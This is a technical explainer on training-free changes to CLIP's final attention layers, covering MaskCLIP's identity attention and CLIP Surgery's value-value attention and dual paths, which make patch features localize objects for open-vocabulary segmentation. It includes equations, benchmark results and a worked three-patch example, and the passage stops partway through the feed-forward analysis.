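# Training-free changes to CLIP's attention that make its patch features localize objects

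## How CLIP scores an image, and why its patches do not line up with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Given a photograph and the sentence "a photo of a dog", it returns a single number. CLIP can classify the photograph by scoring it against one such sentence per category and choosing the category with the highest score.

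CLIP's score measures how well a text matches a whole image, but many uses require knowing which part of the image matches, such as where the dog is in a photo. The image encoder most people use with CLIP divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, so an obvious approach is to compare each patch's vector with the text. The resulting maps are speckled and often brighter on the background than on the dog. Since late 2021, researchers have fixed much of this with training-free changes, which keep the same weights but slightly alter the computation.

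### Two encoders and one score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each ends in a linear projection into a shared vector space. The text vector $t$ comes from the output at the token that marks the end of the text. Call the image vector $y_0$ (the zero will make sense shortly). The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

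$$s(I,t)=\cos(y_0,t)=\frac{y_0\cdot t}{\lVert y_0\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert} \tag{1}$$

Training is contrastive. From a batch of $B$ pairs the procedure computes all $B^2$ scores, and it adjusts both encoders so that each image scores highest with its own caption and each caption with its own image. With $S_{bc}=e^{\tau}\cos(y_0^{(b)},t^{(c)})$ for image $b$ and caption $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{bb}}}{\sum_c e^{S_{bc}}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{bb}}}{\sum_c e^{S_{cb}}}\right] \tag{2}$$

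Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image came with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The factor $e^{\tau}$ is learned and capped at 100. At the cap, increasing a caption's cosine by only 0.05 multiplies its odds by about 150.

CLIP matched the classification accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

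### The last block of the image encoder

CLIP has two kinds of image encoder, convolutional ResNets and vision transformers. Most work on patch features concerns the transformers, particularly ViT-B/16, the "base" size, which divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares. A linear map turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers, its patch token. The encoder puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front, adds a learned position vector to each token, and passes all 197 tokens through twelve blocks of the same design.

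Let $X$ be the input to the last block, with the class token $x_0$ as its first row and the patch tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ below it. The block begins with layer normalization (LN), which brings each token to zero mean and unit variance across its channels and then applies a learned scale and offset. Three learned matrices project the result to queries, keys and values (leaving out bias terms here and below):

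$$Q=\mathrm{LN}(X)W_q,\qquad K=\mathrm{LN}(X)W_k,\qquad V=\mathrm{LN}(X)W_v \tag{3}$$

The block splits the channels of all three into $H$ heads of width $d_h$; ViT-B/16 has twelve heads of 64 channels. Head $m$ computes a table of attention weights:

$$A^{(m)}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{(m)}K^{(m)\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) \tag{4}$$

The softmax makes each row positive with a sum of 1. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ has in the new content of token $i$. This is query-key attention, the kind CLIP was trained with. Each head averages the values with its weights, and the block joins the heads and applies an output projection $W_o$:

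$$X_{\text{attn}}=\left[A^{(1)}V^{(1)},\dots,A^{(H)}V^{(H)}\right]W_o \tag{5}$$

Next the residual connection adds the block's input back in, and a feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token separately, with a residual connection of its own:

$$X_{\text{sum}}=X_{\text{res}}+X_{\text{attn}},\qquad X_{\text{res}}=X \tag{6}$$

$$Z=X_{\text{sum}}+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(X_{\text{sum}})) \tag{7}$$

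After the last block come one more layer normalization and the projection $P$ into the space shared with text:

$$y_i=\mathrm{LN}(z_i)\,P \tag{8}$$

For $i=0$ this is the image vector of equation (1). Tokens exchange information only in equation (5), because every other step processes each row separately.

### What the training loss reaches

The loss in equation (2) uses only $y_0$ from the image encoder, so $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial y_i=0$ for every patch $i\geq 1$. The captions therefore never trained a patch's output to match the word for what the patch shows. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*, attribute CLIP's weak local matching to this and train the model further on pairs of regions and phrases. Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, give the same explanation but do not change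 the weights.

It would be wrong to conclude that training ignores the patches. Within one head, the class token's row of equation (5), before the output projection, is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N}a_{0j}\,v_j,\qquad a_{0j}\propto\exp\!\left(q_0\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)$$

so the score does depend on the keys and values of all the patches, and training shaped both. It does not depend on the patches' queries in this block, on their residual connections, or on what the feed-forward network does to them. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, draw attention to the queries: the query behind the pooled image vector is the only one that pre-training fits in the final attention layer. When a patch computes its own attention row there, it uses a matrix $W_q$ that training adjusted for a different token.

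In the eleven earlier blocks, all parts of a patch token can affect the score because later layers use them. But training optimizes these tokens to be useful to the class token, and nothing in the training objective requires the 57th token to keep describing the 57th square. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distance in one of their own vision transformers and found that most heads in the second half of the network attend widely across the image.

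The architecture did not force this arrangement. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried averaging the patch outputs instead of using the class token, and the classifier did about as well once they changed the learning rate. In a model built that way, the loss would depend on every patch output, but only through the average.

### From patch outputs to maps

A patch map is the similarity of each patch's output to a text vector, laid out on the grid:

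$$M_i(t)=\cos(y_i,t),\qquad i=1,\dots,N \tag{9}$$

To compute the map, we apply equation (8) to every row, as MMSelfSup, an open-source library for training vision models, does. For ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, and software then interpolates it to the size of the image.

There are two common ways to use such a map. For semantic segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, one encodes a sentence for each of $C$ labels and gives each patch the label with the highest similarity:

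$$\hat{c}_i=\arg\max_{c\in\{1,\dots,C\}}M_i(t_c) \tag{10}$$

*ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the baseline, with sentences of the form "a photo of a {label}." *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) notes that one option is to add "background" as a label when some pixels belong to none of the named objects.

The other use is a heatmap for a single label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at the explainability of Contrastive language-image pre-training*, the paper that introduced the method CLIP Surgery, stretch the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1:

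$$\tilde{M}_i(t)=\frac{M_i(t)-\min_j M_j(t)}{\max_j M_j(t)-\min_j M_j(t)} \tag{11}$$

Segmentation picks the most similar label at each patch, while a heatmap shows how one label's similarity varies across patches, so a correction can help one and do nothing for the other. Adding the same amount to every label's similarity at a given patch changes the heatmaps without affecting the segmentation. If a constant is added to one label's similarity at every patch, that label's heatmap stays the same, but some patches may switch labels. Stretching a heatmap's values to a fixed range also guarantees a bright spot somewhere, even when the named object is absent.

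### How researchers measure the maps

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For label $c$, let $P_c$ be the pixels that received the label and $G_c$ the pixels that human annotators gave it:

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{|P_c\cap G_c|}{|P_c\cup G_c|} \tag{12}$$

Papers report it as a percentage, and most use the same eight benchmarks, made from six sets of annotated photographs. PASCAL VOC and PASCAL Context each appear twice, once with the background counted as a class and once with background pixels excluded. The last column below shows Lan and colleagues' figures for the unmodified ViT-B/16.

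| Benchmark | Labels | mIoU, unmodified CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VOC21 | 20 objects and background | 16.2 |
| Context60 | 59 objects and surfaces, and background | 7.7 |
| COCO-Object | 80 objects and background | 5.5 |
| VOC20 | VOC21 without background | 41.8 |
| Context59 | Context60 without background | 9.2 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 objects and surfaces | 4.4 |
| Cityscapes | 19 classes of street scene | 5.5 |
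| ADE20K | 150 objects and surfaces | 2.1 |

Unmodified CLIP scores 4.4 on COCO-Stuff, though other papers report slightly different baselines. Random guessing among the 171 labels would score below 1, so the patch outputs carry some signal, but not much. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) reports scores of around 40 on COCO-Stuff and ADE20K for networks trained on pixel labels.

The much higher score of 41.8 on VOC20 probably overstates how well the model localizes objects. Many VOC photographs show only one or two kinds of object, and VOC20 ignores background pixels, so labeling the whole picture as the right object lowers the score only slightly. The model's score drops to 16.2 when background pixels count. Benchmarks with a background class are therefore a harder test of whether a map finds the object.

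Overlap also misses one kind of error, a map that is systematically the wrong way round. Li and colleagues introduced the mean score contrast (mSC) to detect it. For each image $n$ that contains label $c$, with $G$ the object's pixels, they subtract the average heatmap value off the object from the average on it, and then average over images and over labels:

$$\mathrm{mSC}=\operatorname*{mean}_{c}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{n}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in G}\tilde{M}_i-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\notin G}\tilde{M}_i\right) \tag{13}$$

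The result lies between −100% and 100%. If the object averages 0.4 and its surroundings 0.6, the contrast is −20%, and the map is inverted. Unmodified ViT-B/16 scores between −16.7% and −23.4% on the four datasets that Li and colleagues tried. Wang and colleagues show how this can look in a segmentation of a flamingo standing in water, where CLIP labels the flamingo "water" and the water "flamingo".

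The mIoU figures from Li and colleagues' heatmap tests are not comparable with those in the table, because the heatmap tests score each label present in the image separately, with no competition between labels. On PASCAL Context, Li and colleagues report 15.8 for the unmodified model with that method and 7.7 for the same model with the argmax of equation (10).

### Localization and faithfulness

Both mIoU and mSC compare a map with an annotator's outline of the object, so they measure localization, which is how well the map agrees with where the named object is. They do not measure faithfulness, which is how well the map agrees with what the model's score depends on. If a model recognized boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful map for "boat" would highlight the water and score lower on both metrics. A map from a separate, excellent boat detector would score very well on localization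 but would not show why the first model gave its score. Testing faithfulness requires a different experiment, such as covering parts of the image and recording how $s(I,t)$ changes.

The patch map is not necessarily faithful to CLIP's score, even in the unmodified model. By equation (1), the score depends only on $y_0$ and $t$, so replacing all 196 patch outputs with random numbers would not change it. Li and colleagues nevertheless regard the similarity map as CLIP's most direct explanatory cue, because it requires no further operation such as back-propagation.

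Other maps are computed from the score itself. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) write the class token's output as a sum of terms, one for each layer, head and image position. Summing the terms for position $i$ gives a vector $c_i$, whose inner product with $t$ is that position's direct contribution to the score. The resulting map leaves out indirect effects, where one layer's output changes what a later layer does.

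### What can be altered without training

Equations (3) to (9) leave a limited number of places to intervene:

- **The attention weights.** One can replace $A$ in equation (5), for example with the identity matrix, so that each patch keeps only its own value, or with self-self attention, which compares queries with queries, keys with keys or values with values.
- **The residual connection.** One can shrink or drop $X_{\text{res}}$ in equation (6).
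- **The feed-forward network.** One can drop the second term of equation (7), which leaves $Z=X_{\text{sum}}$.
- **The layers affected.** The change can apply to the last block alone or to several. It can also run on a parallel path, so that the original computation still delivers the original score.
- **The scores afterwards.** One can leave the encoder as it is and correct the similarities of equation (9), for instance by subtracting what all labels have in common.

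Published methods usually combine several of these changes, so a gain in mIoU alone is not enough to identify which one produced it. It is still unclear which changes matter, and whether the resulting map shows the basis for CLIP's score or the output of a different model with the same weights.

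## The view that the values already hold local content: MaskCLIP

Zhou and colleagues first tried to adapt CLIP to segmentation in the usual way. They put the weights of CLIP's image encoder into DeepLab, a standard segmentation network, added a small network to turn text vectors into classifier weights, and trained the resulting model on images with labels for only some of the classes. The model did well on those classes but failed on the others. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training had broken the match between image features and text, so they looked for a method that doesn't change any of CLIP's weights. Their method, MaskCLIP, takes each patch's value from the last attention layer, passes it through the layers that normally follow attention, and compares the output with the text vectors.

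### The weighted-sum argument

The argument for doing this is clearest for CLIP's ResNet encoders. A ResNet turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $x_i$, which most classifiers simply average. CLIP ends instead with an attention layer whose only query, $\bar q$, comes from the average of the grid. With keys $k_i$, values $v_i$, a scaling constant $C$ and a linear output layer $F$, and leaving out the split into heads, the image vector is

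$$y_0=F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big),\qquad a_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{\bar q\cdot k_i}{C}\right) \tag{14}$$

Because $F$ is linear and the weights sum to 1, $F$ can move inside the sum. Taking the inner product with a text vector then gives

$$y_0=\sum_i a_i\,F(v_i),\qquad y_0\cdot t=\sum_i a_i\,\big(F(v_i)\cdot t\big) \tag{15}$$

So, before normalization, the image's match with "dog" is a weighted average of how well each $F(v_i)$ matches "dog". Each $F(v_i)$ belongs to one position and can be compared with text. Zhou and colleagues believe the pooled vector can represent the whole image because $F(v_i)$ "already captures a rich response of local semantics". They also argue that CLIP has to separate a batter, a swing and an umpire in a photograph to match it with a caption about them.

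They call this a hypothesis, and equation (15) does not prove it, because training constrains only the sum. Adding a vector to $F(v_i)$ at one position and subtracting a suitably scaled copy at another would leave the score unchanged, so the content for "dog" could in principle be at a position showing grass. A position with a very small $a_i$ barely affects the score, so its value is almost unconstrained. However, the same value projection and the same $F$ serve every position in every image, so errors that cancel in one image would also have to cancel in 400 million others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how local the values are.

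### Identity attention

In an ordinary attention layer, the output for patch $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_jW_o$. MaskCLIP uses $v_iW_o$, which is the same expression with $a_{ii}=1$ and every other weight at zero. In the notation of equation (5), each head's attention matrix becomes the identity:

$$A^{(m)}=I\quad\Longrightarrow\quad X_{\text{attn}}=V W_o \tag{16}$$

Wang and colleagues describe MaskCLIP this way and note that it is equivalent to local attention with a window of one patch. Queries and keys no longer affect the output, so the program need not compute them. The two remaining projections treat each position separately, so Zhou and colleagues implement them as 1×1 convolutions, with the text vectors as the weights of the final classifier.

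For a ResNet that is the whole method, because attention pooling is the last step and has no residual connection. A transformer block does have one, so the transformer version of MaskCLIP adds the block's input back. The code in *CLIP-DINOiser*, adapted from the original MaskCLIP code, has the full path:

$$u_i=x_i+v_iW_o,\qquad z_i=u_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i)),\qquad y_i=\mathrm{LN}(z_i)P \tag{17}$$

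Only the attention weights differ from the original block. But the weighted-sum argument is weaker here. Equation (15) no longer holds exactly, because a residual term is added to the weighted sum and the result passes through the feed-forward network and layer normalization, which are both nonlinear. Equation (17) also includes $x_i$, the patch's own residual term, which the weighted-sum argument does not justify.

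### Two refinements

Identity attention discards the keys, although training shaped them. Zhou and colleagues treat a key as a description of its patch and reason that patches with similar keys should get similar labels. If $p_i(c)$ is the confidence in class $c$ at patch $i$, key smoothing replaces it with

$$\tilde p_i(c)=\sum_j \cos(k_i,k_j)\,p_j(c) \tag{18}$$

Prompt denoising deals with the length of the label list. Most of the 59 or 171 labels in a benchmark do not appear in a given photograph, and each absent one is a chance to make a mistake. The method drops a label unless at least one patch is fairly confident of it:

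$$\text{keep } c \text{ only if } \max_i p_i(c)\ge 0.5 \tag{19}$$

Both refinements act on the predictions and leave the features as they are.

### The original results

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 512 by 512 pixel images, averaging the text vectors of 85 sentence templates for each class. The baseline ran the last attention layer unmodified at every position. The figures are mIoU, and those for PASCAL Context exclude the background class.

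| | PASCAL Context, ResNet-50 | PASCAL Context, ViT-B/16 | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-50 | COCO-Stuff, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 8.3 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| MaskCLIP | 18.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| with key smoothing | 21.0 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| with prompt denoising | 19.0 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| with both | 21.8 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 14.6 |

Removing the query-key mixing from one layer more than doubled every score. This is good evidence that the mixing does harm, but weaker evidence that the values already hold local content, at least in the transformer, where the residual connection and the feed-forward network also contribute to the output. The scores were also far below those of supervised models. A network with the same ViT-B/16 design, which Zhou and colleagues trained on PASCAL Context's pixel labels, reached 54.5. The paper's headline figures, which are much higher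 than MaskCLIP's, come from MaskCLIP+, a separate segmentation network that they trained on MaskCLIP's predictions.

Image size also affected the results. On PASCAL Context, the ViT-B/16 version scored 22.7 at 224 pixels, 23.0 at 336 and 21.7 at 520. Combining the three gave 26.3, slightly more than both refinements together had achieved. Larger images give a finer grid but differ from the size the model was trained on. Later papers, which use other image sizes and usually slide a window over the picture, report higher scores for the same method. Wang and colleagues report 26.4 on PASCAL Context and 16.7 on COCO-Stuff, and these are the figures to compare with newer methods.

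Zhou and colleagues also corrupted the PASCAL Context images with noise, blur, spatter and JPEG compression at five levels of severity. At the mildest level, the ViT-B/16 version lost at most 4.4 points. At the most severe, Gaussian noise cut its score from 21.7 to 6.8 and the ResNet-50 version's from 18.5 to 2.1, while defocus blur cut them to 15.5 and 6.6. The supervised network dropped from 54.5 to 5.1 under the same Gaussian noise, below the ViT-B/16 version's score. MaskCLIP had no such advantage under severe Gaussian blur, where it kept 65% of its clean score and the supervised network kept 68%. The value features therefore seem unusually tolerant of pixel noise, but not of image damage in general.

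MaskCLIP could separate red cars from yellow ones and Batman from the Joker in pictures from the web, distinctions for which no segmentation benchmark has labels. When Zhou and colleagues added more Batman characters to the label set, it labelled Batman's jaw as James Gordon, the police commissioner, and part of the Joker's suit as the Penguin. A bare jaw looks much the same on Batman and Gordon, and they concluded that MaskCLIP sometimes "cannot see broadly enough". In another picture it labelled a teddy bear as bedclothes, but the label set had no bear, so this error is weak evidence about localization.

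Key smoothing had the opposite problem. In one example it labelled every pixel "horse", and Zhou and colleagues found that a few classes often dominate its output. This may be because the sum in equation (18) runs over the whole image, with no softmax to suppress the weaker similarities. If most keys in an image resemble each other, every patch receives nearly the same total and is assigned the class with the highest overall confidence.

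### What a patch loses without its neighbours

The main objection to identity attention is that it stops patches from exchanging information in the last block. The eleven earlier blocks have already mixed the tokens, so each patch carries some context, but nothing in the last block makes the features of two neighbouring patches of the same dog more alike. Wang and colleagues argue that the features may then depend too much on low-level detail, which makes the maps noisy. Hajimiri and colleagues add that adjacent patches often belong to the same class, so a patch should attend to its surroundings as well as itself. In an example from Lan and colleagues, MaskCLIP finds the foreground and the background but leaves a lot of noise in both.

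The best measurement of this cost comes from *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of combining the same last-layer values in one test pipeline. Using each patch's own value gave an average of 26.3 mIoU over the five benchmarks without a background class, while averaging the values over patches with similar queries gave 37.5. Post-processing results are consistent with this. When Wang and colleagues added a step that refines the finished masks, MaskCLIP's average over eight benchmarks rose by 3.5 points. The same step added 1.9 points to their own method, SCLIP, which already averages over similar patches.

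More context does not help by itself, because the result depends on which patches it comes from. With CLIP's own attention weights, it is hard to do better than MaskCLIP, in which each patch attends only to itself. Wang and colleagues also kept CLIP's query-key attention but confined it to a small window around each patch. With a window three patches wide, the score on VOC21 was 42.9, about the same as MaskCLIP's 43.4. It dropped to 30.5 with a window of five and 28.1 with a window of seven. Making the attention more selective did not help either. When each patch took its content from the single token with the highest query-key score, the result was 14.8, worse than the 18.8 of unmodified CLIP.

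In some tasks, a value-only readout is hard to beat even with better attention weights. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, tested one on a task where the model is given an object's bounding box and must pick the right caption from eleven. The ten wrong captions each change one attribute, such as colour or material. With ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, the patches' own values gave 19.0% accuracy, where chance is about 9%. Averaging the values across patches by value-value similarity gave 18.4%, and averaging by query-query similarity gave 10.0%. In segmentation on PASCAL VOC, however, value-value averaging scored 44.0 and the value-only readout 35.6. The results probably differ because the caption task already averages the features inside the box, so mixing patches beforehand adds little except content from outside it.

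### Values as carriers of the class token's content

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reconstructing CLIP for Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception*, a paper at the CVPR conference in 2026, extend the weighted-sum argument from the last layer to all of them. Each block adds a weighted sum of values to the class token. If one sets aside the feed-forward networks, which only transform each token separately, the final class token draws its visual content from

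$$c^{(L)}\leftarrow\sum_{l=1}^{L}A^{(l)}v^{(l)} \tag{20}$$

where $A^{(l)}$ stands for the attention weights and projections of layer $l$. The arrow means that information flows from right to left, not that the two sides are equal. They conclude that values from several layers, and not just the last, are the right raw material for patch features.

They also argue against averaging over patches at all. Suppose the target for a region $r$ is a linear function of its own value $v_r$ plus noise, and a model tries to match it with an average that gives weight $S_{rj}$ to patch $j$. Even if the model fits the region's own part perfectly, the expected squared error gains a term

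$$\Delta\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j\in U_r}S_{rj}^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert R\,v_j\rVert^2 \tag{21}$$

where $U_r$ is the set of patches unrelated to the region and $R$ is a learned projection. Any weight on an unrelated patch therefore costs something. The premise does much of the work here, though. If $v_r$ alone determines the target up to noise, averaging over related patches has nothing to offer. In a frozen CLIP each value is itself a noisy reading of what its patch shows, and averaging several readings can reduce the noise, as the TraceCLIP comparison indicates.

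Their method, DenseRC, trains the model, so its results do not describe CLIP's original values. A student copy of CLIP learns to match its features for a region to the class token that frozen CLIP computes from a crop of that region. It also learns to copy the similarities between patches in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. After this training, leaving out attention worked best for detecting object categories that the detector had not trained on, with an average precision of 44.4, compared with 42.3 for query-query attention and 39.1 for query-key attention. Using values from several layers instead of only the last raised average precision from 41.9 to 44.4, and a learned weighting of the heads raised it to 45.6. On ADE20K segmentation, the same choices changed the score by less than two points. Training may well have made the features of neighbouring patches agree, which a frozen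 model achieves only by averaging.

The same caution applies to *Refining CLIP's Spatial Awareness* (2025), which reports up to 38.2 on PASCAL Context and 25.0 on COCO-Stuff with MaskCLIP's readout. The readout is training-free, but it is applied to a CLIP model that has been trained further.

Liu, Shi and colleagues tested the values directly, using the original weights. They averaged patch features inside the true bounding boxes of COCO objects and checked whether the result was closest to the right category name. With ViT-B/16, last-layer values were right 8.4% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the unmodified patch outputs. Accuracy rose to 43.1% when they first multiplied each head's value at a patch by the class token's attention to that patch.

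These weights, which MaskCLIP leaves out, let the patches that contribute most to the class token dominate the average over the box. They also emphasise some heads over others within each patch. Neither effect should make so much difference if every value matched text well on its own. Yet in segmentation, where each patch is classified separately, the weighted features averaged 25.6 mIoU, slightly below the 26.3 of the plain values. The values evidently hold local content that text can match, but much of the match between text and their average over a box comes from how the class token weights patches and heads.

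## The view that attention links the wrong patches: CLIP Surgery

MaskCLIP stops patches from exchanging information in the last block. In CLIP Surgery (preprint 2023, *Pattern Recognition* 2025), Li and colleagues also blame CLIP's attention weights, but they keep the exchange and change which patches take part in it. They attribute CLIP's inverted maps to query-key attention, which they say connects patches that show different things. If a dog patch takes most of its new content from grass patches, and the grass patches take much of theirs from the dog, the dog patch's vector ends up matching "grass" and the grass patches' vectors end up matching "dog".

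The same group had first attributed the inverted maps to pooling, the step that combines the patches into one image vector. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) found inverted maps in both ResNets and vision transformers. They froze CLIP and trained a new pair of linear projections, one for images and one for text, with different kinds of pooling. The maps stayed inverted with average and attention pooling, but not with max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each channel across all patches. They concluded that averaging lets object features move to the background and background features move to the object.

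The later paper attributes the problem to the attention layers that produce the patch features. The two explanations overlap because a CLIP ResNet's only attention layer is its pooling layer.

### Measuring where a patch attends

To test the diagnosis, Li and colleagues measured how much of a patch's attention falls on the named object. They take the patch $i$ with the highest similarity to the label and average its last-layer attention weights $a_{ij}$ over the heads. With $G_j=1$ for patches on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share is

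$$r=\frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\,G_j}{\sum_j a_{ij}} \tag{22}$$

CLIP Surgery averages $r$ over images and then over labels to get its foreground-attention measure, mFSR. It also plots the proportion of samples in which $r$ exceeds each threshold. Most samples pass with the paper's proposed attention, but few do with query-key attention.

This result is hard to interpret, partly because the score depends on the object's size. A patch that attended evenly to the whole image would score the object's share of the area, so small objects get low scores even if attention does not avoid them. The choice of patch is a bigger problem. In an inverted map, the highest-scoring patch usually lies on the background. If it attends to other background patches, it scores close to zero even though those links are correct. If each method picks the patch from its own map, part of the difference between methods comes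 from the patch's location rather than its attention.

Later work avoids this problem. Zohra and colleagues chose patches on the object itself, such as a bicycle frame, a horse's front legs and a shirt collar, and plotted their attention in the last block of ViT-B/16. Query-key attention spread across the whole image, including the background, while attention based on the similarity of values concentrated on the object. These are selected examples, but *CorrCLIP* (2024) reports a more systematic test, which varies the proportion of attention between patches of different classes. Segmentation got worse as that proportion rose, while attention between patches of the same class helped.

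*Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) instead attributes the fault to a few "global patches" that receive high weights from every other patch. Since the weights in each row must sum to 1, little weight remains for patches that show the same thing. In both accounts, a dog patch receives too little content from the rest of the dog.

### Value-value attention

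Queries and keys come from two separately learned matrices, so a patch need not score highly with itself or with another patch that looks identical. Li and colleagues attribute the wrong connections to this and to a lack of local supervision, which would have trained the matrices to match patches that belong together.

Their replacement, value-value attention, uses the values for both purposes. In the notation of equation (4), each head computes

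$$A^{(m)}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{V^{(m)}V^{(m)\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) \tag{23}$$

and then averages the same values with these weights. The score between two patches, before scaling, is

$$v_i\cdot v_j=\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij} \tag{24}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their values. If all values have similar lengths, a patch gives the highest weight to itself and the next highest to patches whose values point in nearly the same direction. Since the values are also what the head averages, each patch mixes mainly with patches whose content already resembles its own.

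Patch $i$ attends more to patch $j$ than to itself whenever $\lVert v_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}>\lVert v_i\rVert$, so a patch with an unusually long value vector can attract weight from many others. The code released in xmed-lab's *CLIP Surgery* repository does not normalize the values in vision transformers. It has a setting for ResNets that normalizes them and multiplies the scale by eight, but the code that builds the ResNet encoder leaves this setting off.

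### A three-patch example

Suppose an image has one dog patch and two grass patches. Each patch's value has two coordinates, which measure its match with "dog" and "grass" respectively. The dog patch has the value $(1,0)$ and each grass patch has $(0,1)$. This example omits the residual connection, the feed-forward network and normalization.

Suppose that query-key attention gives the dog patch weights of $(0.1, 0.45, 0.45)$ on the three patches, and each grass patch weights of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. The dog patch's output is then

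$$0.1\,(1,0)+0.45\,(0,1)+0.45\,(0,1)=(0.1,\,0.9)$$

and each grass patch's output is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The map for "dog" is bright on the grass and dark on the dog, although every value is correct.

With a scale of 2 in place of $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, the dog patch's value-value attention scores are $(2,0,0)$, so its weight on itself is $e^2/(e^2+2)\approx 0.79$. A grass patch's scores are $(0,2,2)$, so its weight on the dog patch is $1/(1+2e^2)\approx 0.06$.

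| Attention | Output of the dog patch | Output of each grass patch |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key, with the weights above | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.80, 0.20) |
| Identity, as in MaskCLIP | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Value-value, scale 2 | (0.79, 0.21) | (0.06, 0.94) |

Both replacements correct the inversion. Identity attention does better here because the values contain no noise, so averaging can only mix in content from the wrong patches.

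This leakage grows with the size of the background. With $n$ grass patches, the dog patch's weight on itself is $e^2/(e^2+n)$, which falls below one half at $n=8$. With ten grass patches, the dog patch's output is about $(0.42, 0.58)$ and each grass patch's is $(0.01, 0.99)$. The heatmap for "dog" is still brightest on the dog, but a segmentation that picks the best label for each patch labels the dog patch "grass". Small objects are therefore harder for value-value attention, at least where the residual connection does not restore enough of the patch's own content.

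In the same example, if all three patches attended evenly to the whole image, each would have the output $(0.33, 0.67)$ and the map would be flat rather than inverted. The map inverts only if the grass patches take more content from the dog than the dog patch does. The diffuse attention that Zohra and colleagues observed can therefore explain weak and noisy maps, but it can explain inverted ones only if there is also some such asymmetry.

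### A second path through the encoder

CLIP Surgery applies value-value attention to several blocks, and this creates a difficulty. A transformer block works on the output of the block before it, so changing one block gives the next an input that it never met in training. Li and colleagues avoid this with dual paths. The original encoder runs unchanged, and from block 7 onward a second path collects the outputs of value-value attention. Let $X^{(l)}$ be the tokens that enter block $l$ of the original encoder, and $g_l$ the block's attention layer with the weights of equation (23), including its layer normalization and output projection. For a twelve-block encoder such as ViT-B/16, the second path ends with

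$$\hat X=X^{(7)}+\sum_{l=7}^{12}g_l\big(X^{(l)}\big) \tag{25}$$

Every term in the sum takes its input from the original path, so the second path only adds up the terms. The feed-forward networks of blocks 7 to 12 still run in the original path and affect later terms through $X^{(l)}$, but their outputs do not enter the sum directly. The usual final normalization and projection turn $\hat X$ into patch vectors for the map. The code takes the class token from the original path, so CLIP's score for the image does not change.

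For the 24-block ViT-L/14, xmed-lab's code also changes the last six blocks, so the second path starts at block 19. In a ResNet, the second path consists only of value-value attention in the pooling layer.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of this design on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16. The figures are mean score contrast, and a negative value means the map is inverted.

| Variant | mSC (%) |
|---|---|
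| Unmodified CLIP | −16.7 |
| Value-value attention in the last block only | 29.1 |
| Several blocks, single path | −7.7 |
| Several blocks, dual paths | 32.3 |
| Dual paths, feed-forward outputs only | −4.3 |
| Dual paths, attention outputs only | 34.3 |

Changing several blocks in a single path nearly cancels the benefit, and the second path restores it. But the last block alone provides about 90% of the total gain. Where the second path starts also matters little. On COCO, mSC varied by only 0.42 points for starting blocks between 1 and 10. The last few attention layers probably supply most of the content that matches the text.

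### The case for leaving out the feed-forward networks

The decision to leave out the feed-forward networks came from a separate analysis. Each attention layer and each feed-forward network adds a vector $u$ to the class token. Li and colleagues multiply this vector by the final projection $P$ and compute its average cosine with the texts $T$ for the labels present in the image, which they call affinity:

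$$a(u)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos(uP,\,t) \tag{26}$$

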